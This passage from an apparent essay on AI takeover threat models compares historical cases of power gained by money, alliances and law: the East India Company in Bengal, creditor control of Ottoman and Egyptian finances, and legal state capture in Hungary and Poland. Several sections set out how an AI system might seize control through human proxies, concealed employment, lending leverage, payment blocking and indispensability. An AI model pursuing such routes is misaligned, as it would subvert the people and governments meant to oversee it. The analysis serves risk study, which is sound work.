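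The Company then decided to replace the nawab. According to the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey*, it had an ally in Mahtab Rai, head of Bengal's great banking family, the Jagat Seths. He feared that Siraj would seize his wealth. Mahtab Rai and Clive secretly offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders. When the armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757, Siraj had about 50,000 men and 50 field guns, while Clive had about 3,000 men, 2,100 of them Indian, and a dozen guns. Rain soaked the nawab's powder, but Clive's gunners covered theirs. Mir Jafar's cavalry stayed out of the fighting, and the nawab's army broke. The Company lost 22 men killed and 50 wounded, and inflicted more than 500 casualties.

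Historians disagree about how much the fighting at Plassey mattered. A history of British India published by UCLA says that Clive had settled the result beforehand by winning over Mir Jafar and bribing most of the nawab's soldiers. The National Army Museum gives more credit to Clive's guns. Either way, Plassey is the best example here of a change of government by conspiracy. But Mir Jafar relied on Clive's 3,000 men to do the fighting, and without them he might have waited years to overthrow Siraj.

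### From puppet ruler to tax collector

Mir Jafar became nawab and signed treaties that gave the Company much of what it wanted. Clive did not think the arrangement would last. In January 1759 he wrote to William Pitt, the minister directing Britain's war, that Mir Jafar would stay loyal only while he had no other support, and that Mir Jafar's son was an enemy.

Clive also told Pitt that the Mughal court had asked him to become diwan of Bengal, the official who collected the emperor's revenue. The court had reason to ask, since the nawabs had almost stopped sending money to Delhi. Clive reckoned that the emperor would let the Company have the whole province in return for less than a fifth of its revenue of more than £2 million a year. But he turned the office down because he feared making the nawab jealous and doubted that the Company would send enough troops to support him. A few days before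 writing to Pitt, he had told one of the Company's directors that peace in India "must be made sword in hand".

Clive's letter to Pitt is some of the best evidence on how money and force were related in Bengal. Six years before the Company became diwan, the office was available through an ordinary bargain that suited both sides, but Clive did not think it was worth having without an army.

The trouble Clive expected came from a different puppet ruler, Mir Qasim, whom the Company installed in 1760 in place of his father-in-law, Mir Jafar. Mir Qasim abolished customs duties for all traders, which ended the advantage the Company's employees had, and the dispute led to war. After several defeats he fled west and allied with the ruler of Awadh and the emperor, Shah Alam II. Their combined army may have numbered around 50,000, according to the World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Buxar*. In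 October 1764 Major Hector Munro beat it at Buxar with about 7,000 men. Nobody had arranged the result in advance this time, and the Company lost several hundred killed and wounded.

On 12 August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam made the Company diwan of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which gave it control of their taxes. Foreign creditors would later seek the same control from other governments. Little changed in form. The emperor kept his throne, and the Company promised him a yearly tribute, which it stopped paying within ten years. The nawab kept his title and his formal responsibility for criminal justice. Indian officials went on collecting taxes from the same villages, so a farmer might not have noticed a new government. But the Company now used Bengal's taxes to buy the Indian goods it exported to Britain.

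This is institutional capture on a large scale, and the captured government served its subjects badly. A few years later, perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people died in a famine that Dalrymple says the Company's negligence made worse.

### "From the sword alone"

British writers later argued that nobody had really conquered India. The historian John Seeley made the best-known case in *Expansion of England*, lectures published in 1883. He pointed out that Britain had declared no war on the Mughal emperor, raised no taxes for the purpose and hardly noticed the effort. About four fifths of the Company's soldiers were Indian. He concluded that India had "rather conquered herself", and that the Company's rise was an internal revolution in which several armed groups fought to replace a failing empire and the Company won.

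Seeley was right that most of the Company's soldiers were Indian. By his figures, it had 9,000 Europeans and 45,000 Indians under arms in 1773, and 25,000 Europeans and 130,000 Indians in 1808. But there was still fighting, and because the Company hired, trained and commanded these men, the force was its own under the procurement rule, which counts violence that one party pays another to carry out.

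Seeley also assumed that the Mughals' decline had left authority in India for anyone to take. Welsch (2022) rejects this in *The Company's Sword*, writing that provinces such as Bengal became more independent because their own political systems were growing stronger. The Company therefore took over a working state.

Warren Hastings, the governor whose trial Thurlow presided over, said that the Company derived its original title in Bengal "from the sword alone". He was replying to the politician Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution and accused him of treating the sword as a source of right. Welsch notes that the two men agreed about the facts and differed only about whether conquest could be legitimate. She describes the 1765 grant as a prize that the Company demanded after Buxar.

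Hastings was defending his own record, and a right of conquest would have justified the way he governed. Army officers repeated the phrase for decades because it made them sound indispensable. "Alone" is too strong, because without the Jagat Seths and Mir Jafar the Company might well have lost at Plassey, and without Bengal's money it could hardly have paid for the army that won at Buxar. But the opposite claim, that the Company came to rule by treaty, is weaker still, since the emperor signed the treaty after losing a battle.

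### What money did and what soldiers did

The table separates the two at each stage.

| Stage | Money and alliances | Arms |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-free trade, 1717 | Presents, a medical favour and a threat to withdraw trade won the grant | Almost no part |
| A friendly nawab, 1757 | Bankers and a commander turned against their ruler | Retook Calcutta and beat the troops who still fought |
| Control of taxes, 1765 | The promise of tribute made the grant easier to accept | Defeated the emperor and his allies at Buxar |
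| Keeping control | Taxes paid the soldiers, and local officials collected them | Deterred rivals and put down revolts |

The Company used taxes from one province to pay for soldiers who could take the next. Its army grew from 54,000 men in 1773 to 155,000 in 1808, or about 3% a year. Welsch puts it at more than 150,000 in 1805, already larger than the regular British Army, while Dalrymple gives about 200,000 for 1803. The Company had obtained a tax exemption with money alone, but installing a puppet ruler took another forty years and a war.

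The Company's influence in Britain is a useful comparison, because there it had plenty of money but could not use its army. In 1693 a parliamentary inquiry found that it had been buying influence with shares. It then used the subtler method of backing friendly candidates. Around 40% of members of Parliament came to own its stock, according to Dalrymple. When it ran out of money in 1772, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law to help it sell its surplus tea in America, which led to the Boston Tea Party.

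But this influence did not last. Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773, ended its monopoly on Indian trade in 1813 and, after a great rebellion in India, transferred its territories and army to the Crown in 1858. In Britain, the Company's wealth had bought it favours and perhaps eighty years of delay, but never control. The comparison with Bengal is imperfect, since the British state was much stronger and had a navy. Still, it suggests that a very rich corporation can influence and delay a strong government but is unlikely to control it when it cannot use force.

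### A company that fought less

The Hudson's Bay Company is the best candidate for a company-state that ruled without conquest. Its 1670 charter gave it a vast territory called Rupert's Land, with the right to judge cases, build forts, and make war on indigenous peoples. Phillips and Sharman say that it succeeded more by diplomacy than by war, though armed force was still part of its business. It kept its governing powers for two hundred years, until Canada took over in 1870.

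The Hudson's Bay Company could be peaceful partly because it demanded little. It depended almost entirely on Indigenous trappers for its furs, so it had good reason to stay on good terms with them. Unlike the East India Company, it did not have to collect a land tax from millions of farmers. The people of Rupert's Land mostly went on governing themselves while a company in London owned their country on paper. Its location also helped, since ice closed the bay for much of the year, and Britain had driven its French rivals out of Canada by 1763. In the 19th century the United States became a threat, and both Britain and its Canadian colonies concluded that a trading company could not hold the region.

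The Hudson's Bay Company is good evidence that trade can give a foreign corporation a secure and profitable position without much fighting, but poor evidence that trade can give it control over how people live. An AI system that wanted only resources might be content with an arrangement like Rupert's Land, while one that wanted to decide humanity's future would need control closer to what the East India Company had in Bengal.

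### What an AI system would share with the Company

Of the Company's advantages, patience would carry over best to an AI system. Seeley observed that a corporation could not be killed in battle or die of fever. The Company outlived every governor it sent to India, and an AI system could last as long as someone kept its computers running. An AI system might also be steadier than the Company. In 1758 rivals won control of the Company's board in a bitter election and promptly cancelled their predecessors' appointments in Bengal. An AI system would not have to hold elections, although its developers might retrain or replace it.

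The Company's capital and corporate form are harder for an AI system to copy, because it cannot legally own anything. But distance would hinder it far less. Letters between London and Calcutta took months, and directors often had to trust the judgement of men they could not watch. Copies of one AI system could consult each other in seconds, if they worked towards the same goal.

Local rivalries would be as useful to an AI system as they were to Clive, who found allies in a banker afraid for his fortune and a general who wanted the throne. Kokotajlo (2020) emphasizes such rivalries in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies who resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might likewise be a war between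 groups of humans, one of them advised by AIs that end up as its real rulers.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and his examples support a takeover through human allies better than a takeover without force. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled the capital through him, but this did not secure the people's obedience. Within months the city rose against the Spaniards, who killed the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses.

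### What it would lack

The Company's home state gave it a monopoly and the right to bear arms, and sometimes lent it soldiers. About 600 of the 3,000 men at Plassey belonged to a regiment of the British Army. The public tended to support the Company's wars because they often looked like part of the struggle against France. A misaligned AI system would have no government behind it, at least if people knew it was misaligned.

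An AI system might gain official backing by working inside a company that governments already favour. Several writers now compare technology firms with the East India Company. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarises the political scientist Allison Stanger's argument that AI companies are repeating its gradual colonisation of India at much greater speed. The historian William Dalrymple concedes that these firms have no standing armies, but says they can exert power by refusing a service. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to switch on his Starlink satellite network near occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone attack. An AI system that ran such a network could do the same. But Musk's refusal affected one operation and gave him no say in who governed Ukraine.

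The Company also depended on its European officers, who could turn against it. They made up only 1% or 2% of its army, perhaps 1,500 to 3,000 men in 1805, but they commanded the sepoys. In 1776 and 1809, officers in Madras overthrew or defied civilian governors who threatened their privileges. More than 90% of the European officers in the south joined the 1809 mutiny. The governor, George Barlow, defeated them by appealing directly to the sepoys, but the Company recalled him anyway, and the officers ended up with more influence than before. These men shared their employer's nationality and law, and many hoped to retire rich in England. An AI system would have none of those ties to its commanders. Like Barlow, it might appeal directly to the soldiers, since it could talk to each of them individually, but it would then have to be more persuasive than the officers they lived with.

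Finally, the Company could hire soldiers. Clive told Pitt that Indian troops would readily join because the Company paid and treated them better than local rulers did. Soldiers in 18th-century India often moved between employers, and serving a foreign company was not unusual. Most soldiers today serve their own country, and an AI system could not simply outbid a government for an army. Seeley thought British rule would end almost at once if Indians merely came to feel that helping to maintain it was shameful. Many people would presumably feel that way about serving an AI system that was trying to rule them, so it would have to hide that it was their employer.

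## How did foreign creditors take over the finances of sovereign states?

The East India Company gained control of Bengal's taxes after beating the Mughal emperor's army. A century later, foreign bondholders, mostly investors in London and Paris, took over a large share of the Ottoman Empire's taxes without an army of their own. They succeeded because European governments pressured the Ottoman government, which also had its own reasons to cooperate. In Egypt, a similar takeover ended in revolt and British occupation.

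### Why a lender to a state could seize nothing

A lender can ask a court for a private borrower's property if he stops paying, but 19th-century English courts would not let anyone sue a foreign state over its debts or seize its property, even in London. Peru had pledged its guano, bird droppings sold as fertiliser, to its bondholders. In 1869 one of them asked an English court to make Peru's London agents spend guano money on redeeming bonds, as Peru had promised. The judge refused, saying that such orders would practically let any bondholder declare war on a foreign country.

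Birdal (2010) explains the lender's problem with a simple model in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt*. Suppose an investor lends a government £100 for a year at 6%, and the government earns 10% by investing it. The government keeps £4 if it repays and £110 if it defaults. If this were the last loan, the government would default, and an investor who foresaw this would not lend.

Most governments did repay, and the usual explanation is that they wanted to borrow again. But leaders care less about future credit during a war or a crisis, when they are most likely to default. The penalty for defaulting was also small. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, cite an estimate that a defaulter paid about 0.9 percentage points more interest than it otherwise would have a year after settling with its creditors, and 0.45 points more after ten years.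 On a new loan of £10 million, the extra interest would come to roughly £700,000 over the decade, while a settlement that halved an old debt of £10 million would save £5 million.

Lenders tried to protect themselves by having governments pledge specific revenues, such as customs duties or the salt tax, to specific loans. This made it easier to monitor the borrower, since an agent at the customs house could report whether the money had come in. But government officials still collected the tax, and the government could spend the money on something else or pledge it again. The Ottomans pledged some revenues several times.

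A pledge of revenue was worth more to creditors if the money went to a third party instead of the debtor. Egypt, which was formally part of the Ottoman Empire, paid the sultan a yearly tribute of £681,000. He had pledged it as security for three loans, and Egypt sent it directly to the Bank of England. When he stopped paying his creditors in full, the Bank refused to return the unspent tribute to him, but it could not give it to the bondholders without an order from his ambassador. In 1877 he needed money for a war with Russia, so the bondholders agreed to accept less interest, and he raised a new loan against the part of the tribute that this freed.

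### How the Ottomans came to default

The Ottoman government took its first foreign loan in 1854, while fighting the Crimean War alongside Britain and France. Britain and France guaranteed the interest on the next loan, in 1855, and in return demanded two commissioners to oversee how the Ottomans spent it, according to The Globalist's *Turkey's Financial Crisis* (2002). The government kept borrowing, on worsening terms. In 1874 it issued bonds with a face value of £40 million, but investors would pay only 43.5% of that, or about £17.4 million. It owed 5% interest on the full £40 million, so each year it owed £2 million, or 11.5% of what it had raised.

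In October 1875, after a terrible harvest and a revolt in the Balkans, the Ottoman government announced that it would pay only half the interest on its debt. The following April it stopped almost all payments. By then it had promised more than half of its revenue to its creditors.

British bondholders used the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which investors had founded in 1868, to press their government to intervene (Stolz, 2021, *‘Impossible to provide an accurate estimate’*). The foreign secretary, Lord Derby, told them that by "the invariable rule" Britain did not protect private loans to foreign states. The Corporation had agents abroad and the best library on state finances in the world, and its members argued that British losses were so large that the government had a duty to act.

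Nobody could say how large the British losses were, because brokers did not record the nationality of bond buyers. In April 1878 the president of London's Statistical Society thought an accurate estimate impossible. Three months later, at the Congress of Berlin, the European powers recommended an international commission to supervise the revenues that the Ottomans had pledged to their debts. Stolz doesn't attribute this to the bondholders' campaign alone, since Russia had just defeated the Ottomans and the powers were meeting to revise the peace terms. But the bondholders had made their private losses a diplomatic issue, partly because they knew more about the subject than anyone who might contradict them.

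The Ottoman government first tried to satisfy its creditors without a foreign commission. In November 1879 it let a group of local bankers collect six taxes, including those on salt, tobacco and spirits, to recover its debts to them. The largest lender in the group was the Imperial Ottoman Bank, which British and French investors owned. Birdal points out that the government could cancel this agreement at any time. In early 1881 it threatened to do so unless the bank lent it another million lira to prepare for a possible war with Greece. The bank could only respond by refusing further loans, which would have put the money it had already lent at risk. The bank therefore helped to negotiate a wider settlement with the foreign bondholders, which the government would find much harder to cancel.

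### A tax office run by creditors

The sultan issued the settlement in December 1881 as the Decree of Muharrem. By Birdal's figures, it cut the debt from about £253 million to £106 million. In return, the sultan gave up several revenues until his government had paid off the debt. These included the salt and tobacco monopolies, the stamp, spirits and fish taxes, and a silk tax in some districts. A new body, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, collected the money and passed it to the creditors.

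A council of seven ran the Administration. Two members came from France, one each came from Germany, Austria, Italy and the Ottoman Empire, and one represented both Britain and Holland. Bondholders and banks chose most of them. The Ottoman government could send someone to the meetings and inspect the books but could not interfere. The Administration's share of state revenue was more than a quarter according to Stolz and The Globalist, and more than a third according to Birdal. In 1912 it had more employees than the finance ministry, most of them Ottoman subjects. It also promoted salt exports to India and brought new technology to the silk and wine industries, since a richer empire would pay more tax.

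This was not quite institutional capture, because the creditors took over openly and by decree. They also left the rest of the state alone.

According to Birdal, the government agreed mainly because it feared the commission that the powers had recommended, whose members would have answered to foreign governments. The debt council's members answered first to bondholders, who sometimes took the sultan's side because their income depended on the Ottoman economy. Birdal also points to the government's desperate need for credit. In 1881 even the palace cooks went on strike over unpaid wages. Handing taxes to outsiders was nothing new, since sultans had long sold private contractors the right to collect them. It also helped the sultan politically, because tobacco growers directed their protests at the company that ran the monopoly instead of at him.

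Other historians also emphasise Ottoman choices. Tuncer (2020), in *Leveraging Foreign Control*, argues that foreign control improved the empire's credit because the government was willing and able to cooperate, partly to contain powerful people in the provinces. Şen, in *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)*, describes the Administration as a semi-autonomous body that became part of the Ottoman government. Eldem (2005), in *Ottoman financial integration with Europe*, is more critical, accepting that the new system brought stability but saying it imposed a degree of foreign control that would have been unthinkable ten or twenty years earlier. These accounts are compatible if the government was choosing among bad options, and Birdal himself says the powers imposed the Administration more than the sultan chose it.

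The Ottoman Empire, unlike Egypt, kept its political independence (Tunçer 2015, *Fiscal Control and Political Cooperation*). It had its own army and foreign policy, and in 1914 it went to war against Britain and France, whose investors had held about 70% of its foreign debt before the settlement. Creditors who controlled the state would hardly have allowed that.

The Administration did not need foreign soldiers to collect its taxes from year to year, but force still supported foreign financial control. *The administration of Ottoman Public debt*, a thesis based on Ottoman archives, describes the Administration's struggle against tax evasion. The tobacco company had armed guards, whose fights with smugglers killed many people. In 1905 the Ottoman government refused to recognise a financial commission that the European powers wanted for Macedonia, then an Ottoman region. The powers occupied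 the islands of Mytilene and Lemnos, and the government gave way. Two years later the debt council began to administer an extra customs duty for the powers.

### Egypt, where people revolted

Egypt's ruler, the khedive Ismail, borrowed heavily for canals, roads, bridges and the rebuilding of Cairo, and the country's foreign debt grew fourfold in less than twenty years. In 1876 he stopped paying. European commissioners took charge of the revenues he had pledged, and a British and a French controller supervised the budget. When Ismail tried to end this control in 1879, Britain and France pressed the sultan, still formally his overlord, to depose him. His son Tewfik succeeded him and accepted a settlement that gave the creditors about half of Egypt's revenue.

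Ismail and Tewfik had both accepted foreign control, at least for a time, but many of their subjects had not. Foreigners filled well-paid posts while the government put army officers on half pay to save money. A colonel, Ahmed Urabi, led a movement against both the khedive and the Europeans. Early in 1882 Egypt's assembly claimed the right to vote on the part of the budget that did not go to the creditors, and the foreign controllers objected. In June, riots in Alexandria killed about fifty Europeans and a larger number of Egyptians. The British fleet bombarded the city in July. In September a British army defeated Urabi, and British troops stayed in Egypt until 1956.

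Historians disagree about how much the debt had to do with the invasion. Mitchener and Weidenmier think the creditors' persuasion was critical, and they cite historian Niall Ferguson's point that Prime Minister William Gladstone was a large investor in Egyptian bonds. Other historians stress the attacks on British subjects and property. Britain also cared about the Suez Canal, its shortest route to India, and would have even if Egypt had owed nothing.

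Egypt's khedive kept his throne, as the nawab of Bengal had, while a British official, Evelyn Baring, ran the finances. Within about ten years, the debt fell from ten times yearly tax revenue to five, and Egypt could borrow at about half its earlier interest rate. Ferguson compared Baring's work to an International Monetary Fund mission that could call on the Royal Navy.

The Ottoman Empire escaped this partly because of its size and partly because no European power wanted a rival to get it. Egypt was smaller, and once France declined to take part, Britain could act alone.

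### Forty-three defaults

Mitchener and Weidenmier studied every government default they could find between 1870 and 1913, 43 in all, by 25 countries. In 12 cases foreign governments used or threatened military force, or foreigners took control of the country's finances, measures the economists call "supersanctions". In six more, private creditors took over railways or land. The other 25 defaults led to none of these sanctions. Foreign governments tended to act when the defaulting country mattered to them strategically.

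The 12 supersanctions lasted 11.25 years on average. The average includes threats that ended within a year and control that lasted three decades in Egypt and the Ottoman Empire. Several arrangements were still in place in 1913, when the data end.

| | Supersanctions | Private creditors acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12 | 6 |
| What creditors got | Customs houses, tax collection, or payment under threat | Mostly railways and land |
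| Defaults afterwards | From 47% of the time in default to almost none | Three of the six countries defaulted again within ten years |
| New loans in London | Large only for Egypt, Greece and the Ottoman Empire | None of any size |

Supersanctions also reassured investors. The extra interest that these countries' bonds paid over British government bonds fell by about eight percentage points. Mitchener and Weidenmier used the prices of new bonds to estimate how likely investors thought they were to lose their whole investment. This probability fell from 4.4% to 0.6% for Egypt and from 4.9% to 1.7% for the Ottomans.

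Foreign control let some countries borrow again more cheaply, but it did not necessarily let them borrow more. Only the three countries that gave up control of their finances for many years borrowed large sums in London afterwards. Egypt raised £8.4 million, up from £5.75 million between 1870 and the start of foreign control. But the Ottoman total fell from £17.6 million to £6.5 million, and the Greek total from £9.5 million to £3.6 million. These countries may have raised more in Paris, which the figures leave out.

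Repayment is also an easy test for this kind of control to pass, because the government no longer decides whether to repay once foreigners collect the taxes and pay themselves first. Mitchener and Weidenmier admit that some of the countries might have reformed without intervention, though they think it unlikely because most had defaulted several times.

The best evidence that state backing mattered comes from two countries where creditors first relied on private control of assets and the United States later intervened. In 1893, after Santo Domingo defaulted, American investors bought up its bonds and set up the San Domingo Improvement Company to manage its debts and a railway. By 1897 the company had stopped paying the European bondholders. Two years later an assassin killed the president, and civil war followed. In 1905 the United States took over the customs houses, and the country paid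 its debts for the rest of the period. Costa Rica gave its creditors railway shares but defaulted again, then reached a settlement when the United States threatened to seize its customs houses.

Foreign control of a country's finances could also be a step towards foreign rule. Of the eight countries where foreigners took over the customs or the finances, Tunis, Egypt and Morocco had come under French or British rule by 1913, and American marines occupied Santo Domingo in 1916. Strategic interests may explain both the financial control and the loss of independence, since a power that wanted a territory also had reason to support creditors from its own country who had lent there.

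### What a creditor without a state could enforce

An AI system that lent money through companies would have no navy to enforce its claims, and a government that found out the AI was behind the loans might not feel bound to repay them. The 19th-century record suggests the AI could still do four things.

A creditor could refuse to lend more. This worries a government that needs new loans, but a creditor with a lot at stake can be the one that gives in, as the Ottoman bankers discovered. Being a large lender may not help much. In the 1860s Barings, the world's biggest provider of trade credit, could not make Guatemala pay and asked the British government to intervene, without success. Mitchener and Weidenmier found no general fall in trade after defaults, so merchants were not punishing defaulters on the lenders' behalf.

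A bank could hold up money that passed through its hands, as the Bank of England did with the Egyptian tribute. Creditors can now block payments more easily through the courts, because British and American law since the 1970s has let them sue foreign states over commercial debts. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, a few hedge funds refused the settlement that most bondholders accepted. In 2014 a New York court stopped Argentina from paying those other bondholders until it had paid the funds, and two years later Argentina agreed to pay the funds billions of dollars. The funds didn't need an army because the court had authority over the bank that handled the payments. An AI system that ran the bank's software could block a payment without a court order, though only until the government found another bank.

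An AI system could persuade a government to act for it. The bondholders needed three years and a Russian victory to overturn Lord Derby's rule. An AI system that knew more about public finances than any ministry would have the same sort of advantage as the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, and it might find a government that already wanted a reason to intervene. That government would then supply the force and use it for its own purposes.

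Finally, an AI system could offer a ruler something he wanted, such as cheap credit, more tax revenue or someone else to blame for unpopular taxes. This is probably its best option, and the Ottoman case shows that such arrangements can last for decades. If the system collected the taxes itself, it might also become indispensable, as one that ran an electricity grid could. The Ottoman debt council was easier to do without, because its staff were mostly local people whom the government could have kept on.

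Yet subjects may rebel against terms their ruler has accepted. Egypt's creditors had agreements with two khedives, but officers and members of the assembly rose against them. If people rebelled against taxes that went to an AI system, the system would have to rely on the ruler's police and soldiers, and he might find it safer to cancel the debt.

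## Can a government be captured by legal means?

A ruler who owes money to an AI system can refuse to pay, unless the system controls the government. Several elected leaders have gained that kind of control without soldiers, by passing laws that weakened the courts, the press and the election authorities until hardly anyone could stop them.

Political scientists call this democratic backsliding. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines it as the state-led weakening or elimination of the political institutions that sustain an existing democracy. Bermeo argues that since the Cold War, open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer, while more elected leaders remove the checks on their power one at a time, which she calls executive aggrandizement. Because parliaments and courts approve these changes, they look legitimate and are hard for outside defenders of democracy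 to oppose.

The political scientist Javier Corrales coined the term "autocratic legalism" for the use of law to capture a government, as de Sa e Silva recounts. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele developed the idea. In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), she advises people to suspect any elected leader who persistently attacks the institutions that are supposed to check him. She thinks such leaders follow a script and borrow tactics from each other. They rarely have to break a law, because they have the votes to change it.

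### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and a small allied party won Hungary's election in April 2010 with 52.7% of the party-list vote. The electoral system favoured the largest party, so they got 263 of the 386 seats in parliament. That was more than the two-thirds (258 seats) required to change the constitution, so they could do it without any opposition votes. If seats had matched votes, they would have had about 203 and needed 55 opposition members to agree to every change.

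In its first year the new majority amended the old constitution about a dozen times. One clause required four-fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution, but a two-thirds vote was enough to delete the clause itself, and Fidesz did so. Parliament received the draft of a new constitution in March 2011 and passed it five weeks later, by 262 votes to 44, without a referendum. The new text left many subjects to "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds vote can change, so a later government with an ordinary majority could not undo Fidesz's choices on those subjects.

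Until 2010, most of the parties in parliament had to support a candidate for Hungary's Constitutional Court. Fidesz changed the rule so that it could nominate judges alone, then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and lengthened their terms from nine years to 12. When the court struck down a 98% tax on severance pay, parliament took away most of its power to review tax and budget laws. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of the judges. That year it also abolished their retirement age of 70. Gondola's *Lejárt négy alkotmánybíró megbízatása kedden* (2026) quotes the present government's explanation that several of Fidesz's own judges would otherwise have had to leave early.

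Hungary's parliament cut the retirement age in the ordinary courts from 70 to 62, which forced out about 274 judges and prosecutors. The European Union's highest court ruled against this in 2012, but by then others held many of the senior posts. After András Baka, the head of the supreme court, criticised the changes, parliament renamed his court the Kúria and required its head to have at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. Baka's 17 years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. ABC News' *Hungary's Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026) reports that he lost his post three years early, and that the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2014 that the government had violated his rights.

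The Hungarian government took longer to gain control of the media. In 2010 parliament created a Media Council that could fine broadcasters and award licences. Fidesz nominated all five members for nine-year terms. The public broadcasters cut about 1,000 jobs in 2011. Businessmen close to the government bought newspapers, websites and radio stations, which the state supported with advertising. In November 2018 the owners gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. The government gained much of this control through economic leverage, using public money.

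Fidesz also rewrote the election rules. It cut parliament to 199 seats, redrew the districts and abolished the second round of voting, in which a divided opposition could have united behind its strongest candidate. A new rule added a winning candidate's surplus votes to the party's national total. Ethnic Hungarians abroad gained the vote, and those who used it overwhelmingly chose Fidesz. In 2014 the party's share fell by almost eight points, to 44.9%, yet it won 133 of the 199 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority. It won 133 again in 2018 and 135 in 2022.

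Fidesz briefly lost its supermajority in 2015 after losing two by-elections, but this had little effect on the officials it had already appointed to long terms. Péter Polt, a former Fidesz politician, became prosecutor general in 2010 for a nine-year term that would outlast the next two elections, whoever won them. Critics accused him of letting corruption cases against the party's allies stall. He held the office until 2025, then became president of the Constitutional Court.

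### What happened to the long terms

Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026. n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026) reports that the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than a two-thirds majority requires. The election rules that Fidesz had written to favour the largest party now favoured Tisza. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May.

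He asked the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had installed in 2024, to resign. Sulyok refused. In July parliament voted 139 to six for a constitutional amendment that ended his term, with Fidesz boycotting. Sulyok signed it, saying the law left him no choice, but warned that it set a bad precedent for the separation of powers, according to KosovaPress' *Presidenti i Hungarisë jep dorëheqjen pas amendamentit kushtetues*. Parliament then elected Baka in his place. In his speech Baka said that under Orbán "one party captured the state", as The Irish Times' *Hungarian parliament elects former supreme court head as president* (2026) reports.

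The same amendment brought back the retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. Kovács (2026), in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt*, reports that Polt and three other judges left on 1 September. Fidesz had asked the court to strike down several parts of the amendment. The court refused to consider the request, mainly because Fidesz had limited it in 2013 to checking whether parliament followed the right procedure when changing the constitution.

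| Office | Term | Position by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President | 5 years | Parliament ended Sulyok's term in July |
| Constitutional Court | 12 years, cut to 9 in 2026 | Four judges reached the new age limit, and parliament elected five new ones, all Tisza nominees |
| Prosecutor general | 9 years | Parliament elected Péter Fejes in November |
| Head of the Kúria | 9 years | In post, under pressure to go |
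| Head of the courts' administration | 9 years | In post in October |
| Head of the audit office | 12 years | In post in October |

*Magyar Péter továbbra is le akarja váltani az Orbán-rendszer idején kinevezett közjogi* (Molnár, 2026) lists the last three, and the head of the competition authority, as the senior Orbán-era officials who remained in October. András Varga Zs. became head of the Kúria in 2021 although he had never sat in an ordinary court and the judges' own council had opposed him. In December six members of that council asked President Baka, whom Fidesz had forced out of Varga Zs.'s post, to consider removing him. *Rendkívüli teljes kúriai ülést hívott össze Varga Zs. András* (Haász, 2026) reports that the council had raised 13 objections to his conduct and that three of his own appointees resigned. The Kúria responded to the request by saying that the judges were exceeding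 their powers.

It is disputed whether this restores democracy or captures the state again. Orbán wrote that if this could happen to the president, nobody would be safe tomorrow. Critics outside Fidesz also said that Tisza's hurried election of a constitutional judge in July resembled Orbán's methods. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the removal of Sulyok and Polt "perilous but necessary", which seems fair. The new government has also limited its own future power by capping prime ministers at eight years in office and letting the Constitutional Court choose its own president again. But two-thirds of parliament can still change any of these rules, so the next party to win a landslide could do what Fidesz did.

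### Poland, where the winners had fewer votes

Poland's Law and Justice party took office in 2015 with 37.6% of the vote and 235 of 460 seats, a majority but far short of the 307 needed to change the constitution. The party therefore used ordinary laws and disputed appointments. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had lawfully chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, and swore in others instead. In 2018 parliament began choosing most members of the council that nominates judges. The government also tried to lower the Supreme Court's retirement age, as Fidesz had done, but gave way after the European Union's highest court intervened.

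In Poland's October 2023 election, a record 74% or so of voters turned out, and three opposition groups won 248 seats. The European Union soon released money it had withheld over the state of the courts. Undoing the changes was much slower, because the new government, under Donald Tusk, did not have the three-fifths of parliament it needed to override a presidential veto. President Duda blocked its main court reforms, and in 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice backed, won the presidency with 50.9% of the vote. At that time, more than 2,000 judges appointed through the disputed council were still in their posts.

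Law and Justice had captured less than Fidesz and ruled for half as long, but its changes were harder to undo because its opponents won narrowly. This kind of entrenchment protects a party much better against a small defeat than against a landslide.

Hungary and Poland may have fared better than most declining democracies. The V-Dem Institute, which asks thousands of experts to rate countries' institutions, reported in 2025 that 45 countries were moving towards autocracy and only 19 towards democracy. Of the 45, 27 had been democracies when the decline began, and only nine of them still were. Researchers who use more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, have found less decline, which makes the trend less certain.

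### What an AI system would need

An AI system can't hold office, so it would need a human proxy. Orbán's Hungary suggests how many other people a captured state requires. In 2014, Fidesz had 133 members of parliament, the Constitutional Court had 15 judges and the Media Council had five members. The president, the prosecutor general and the heads of the Kúria, the courts' administration, the audit office and the competition authority bring the total to about 160, in a country of nearly ten million. This is at the lower end of the earlier estimate of 100 to 1,000 posts per state.

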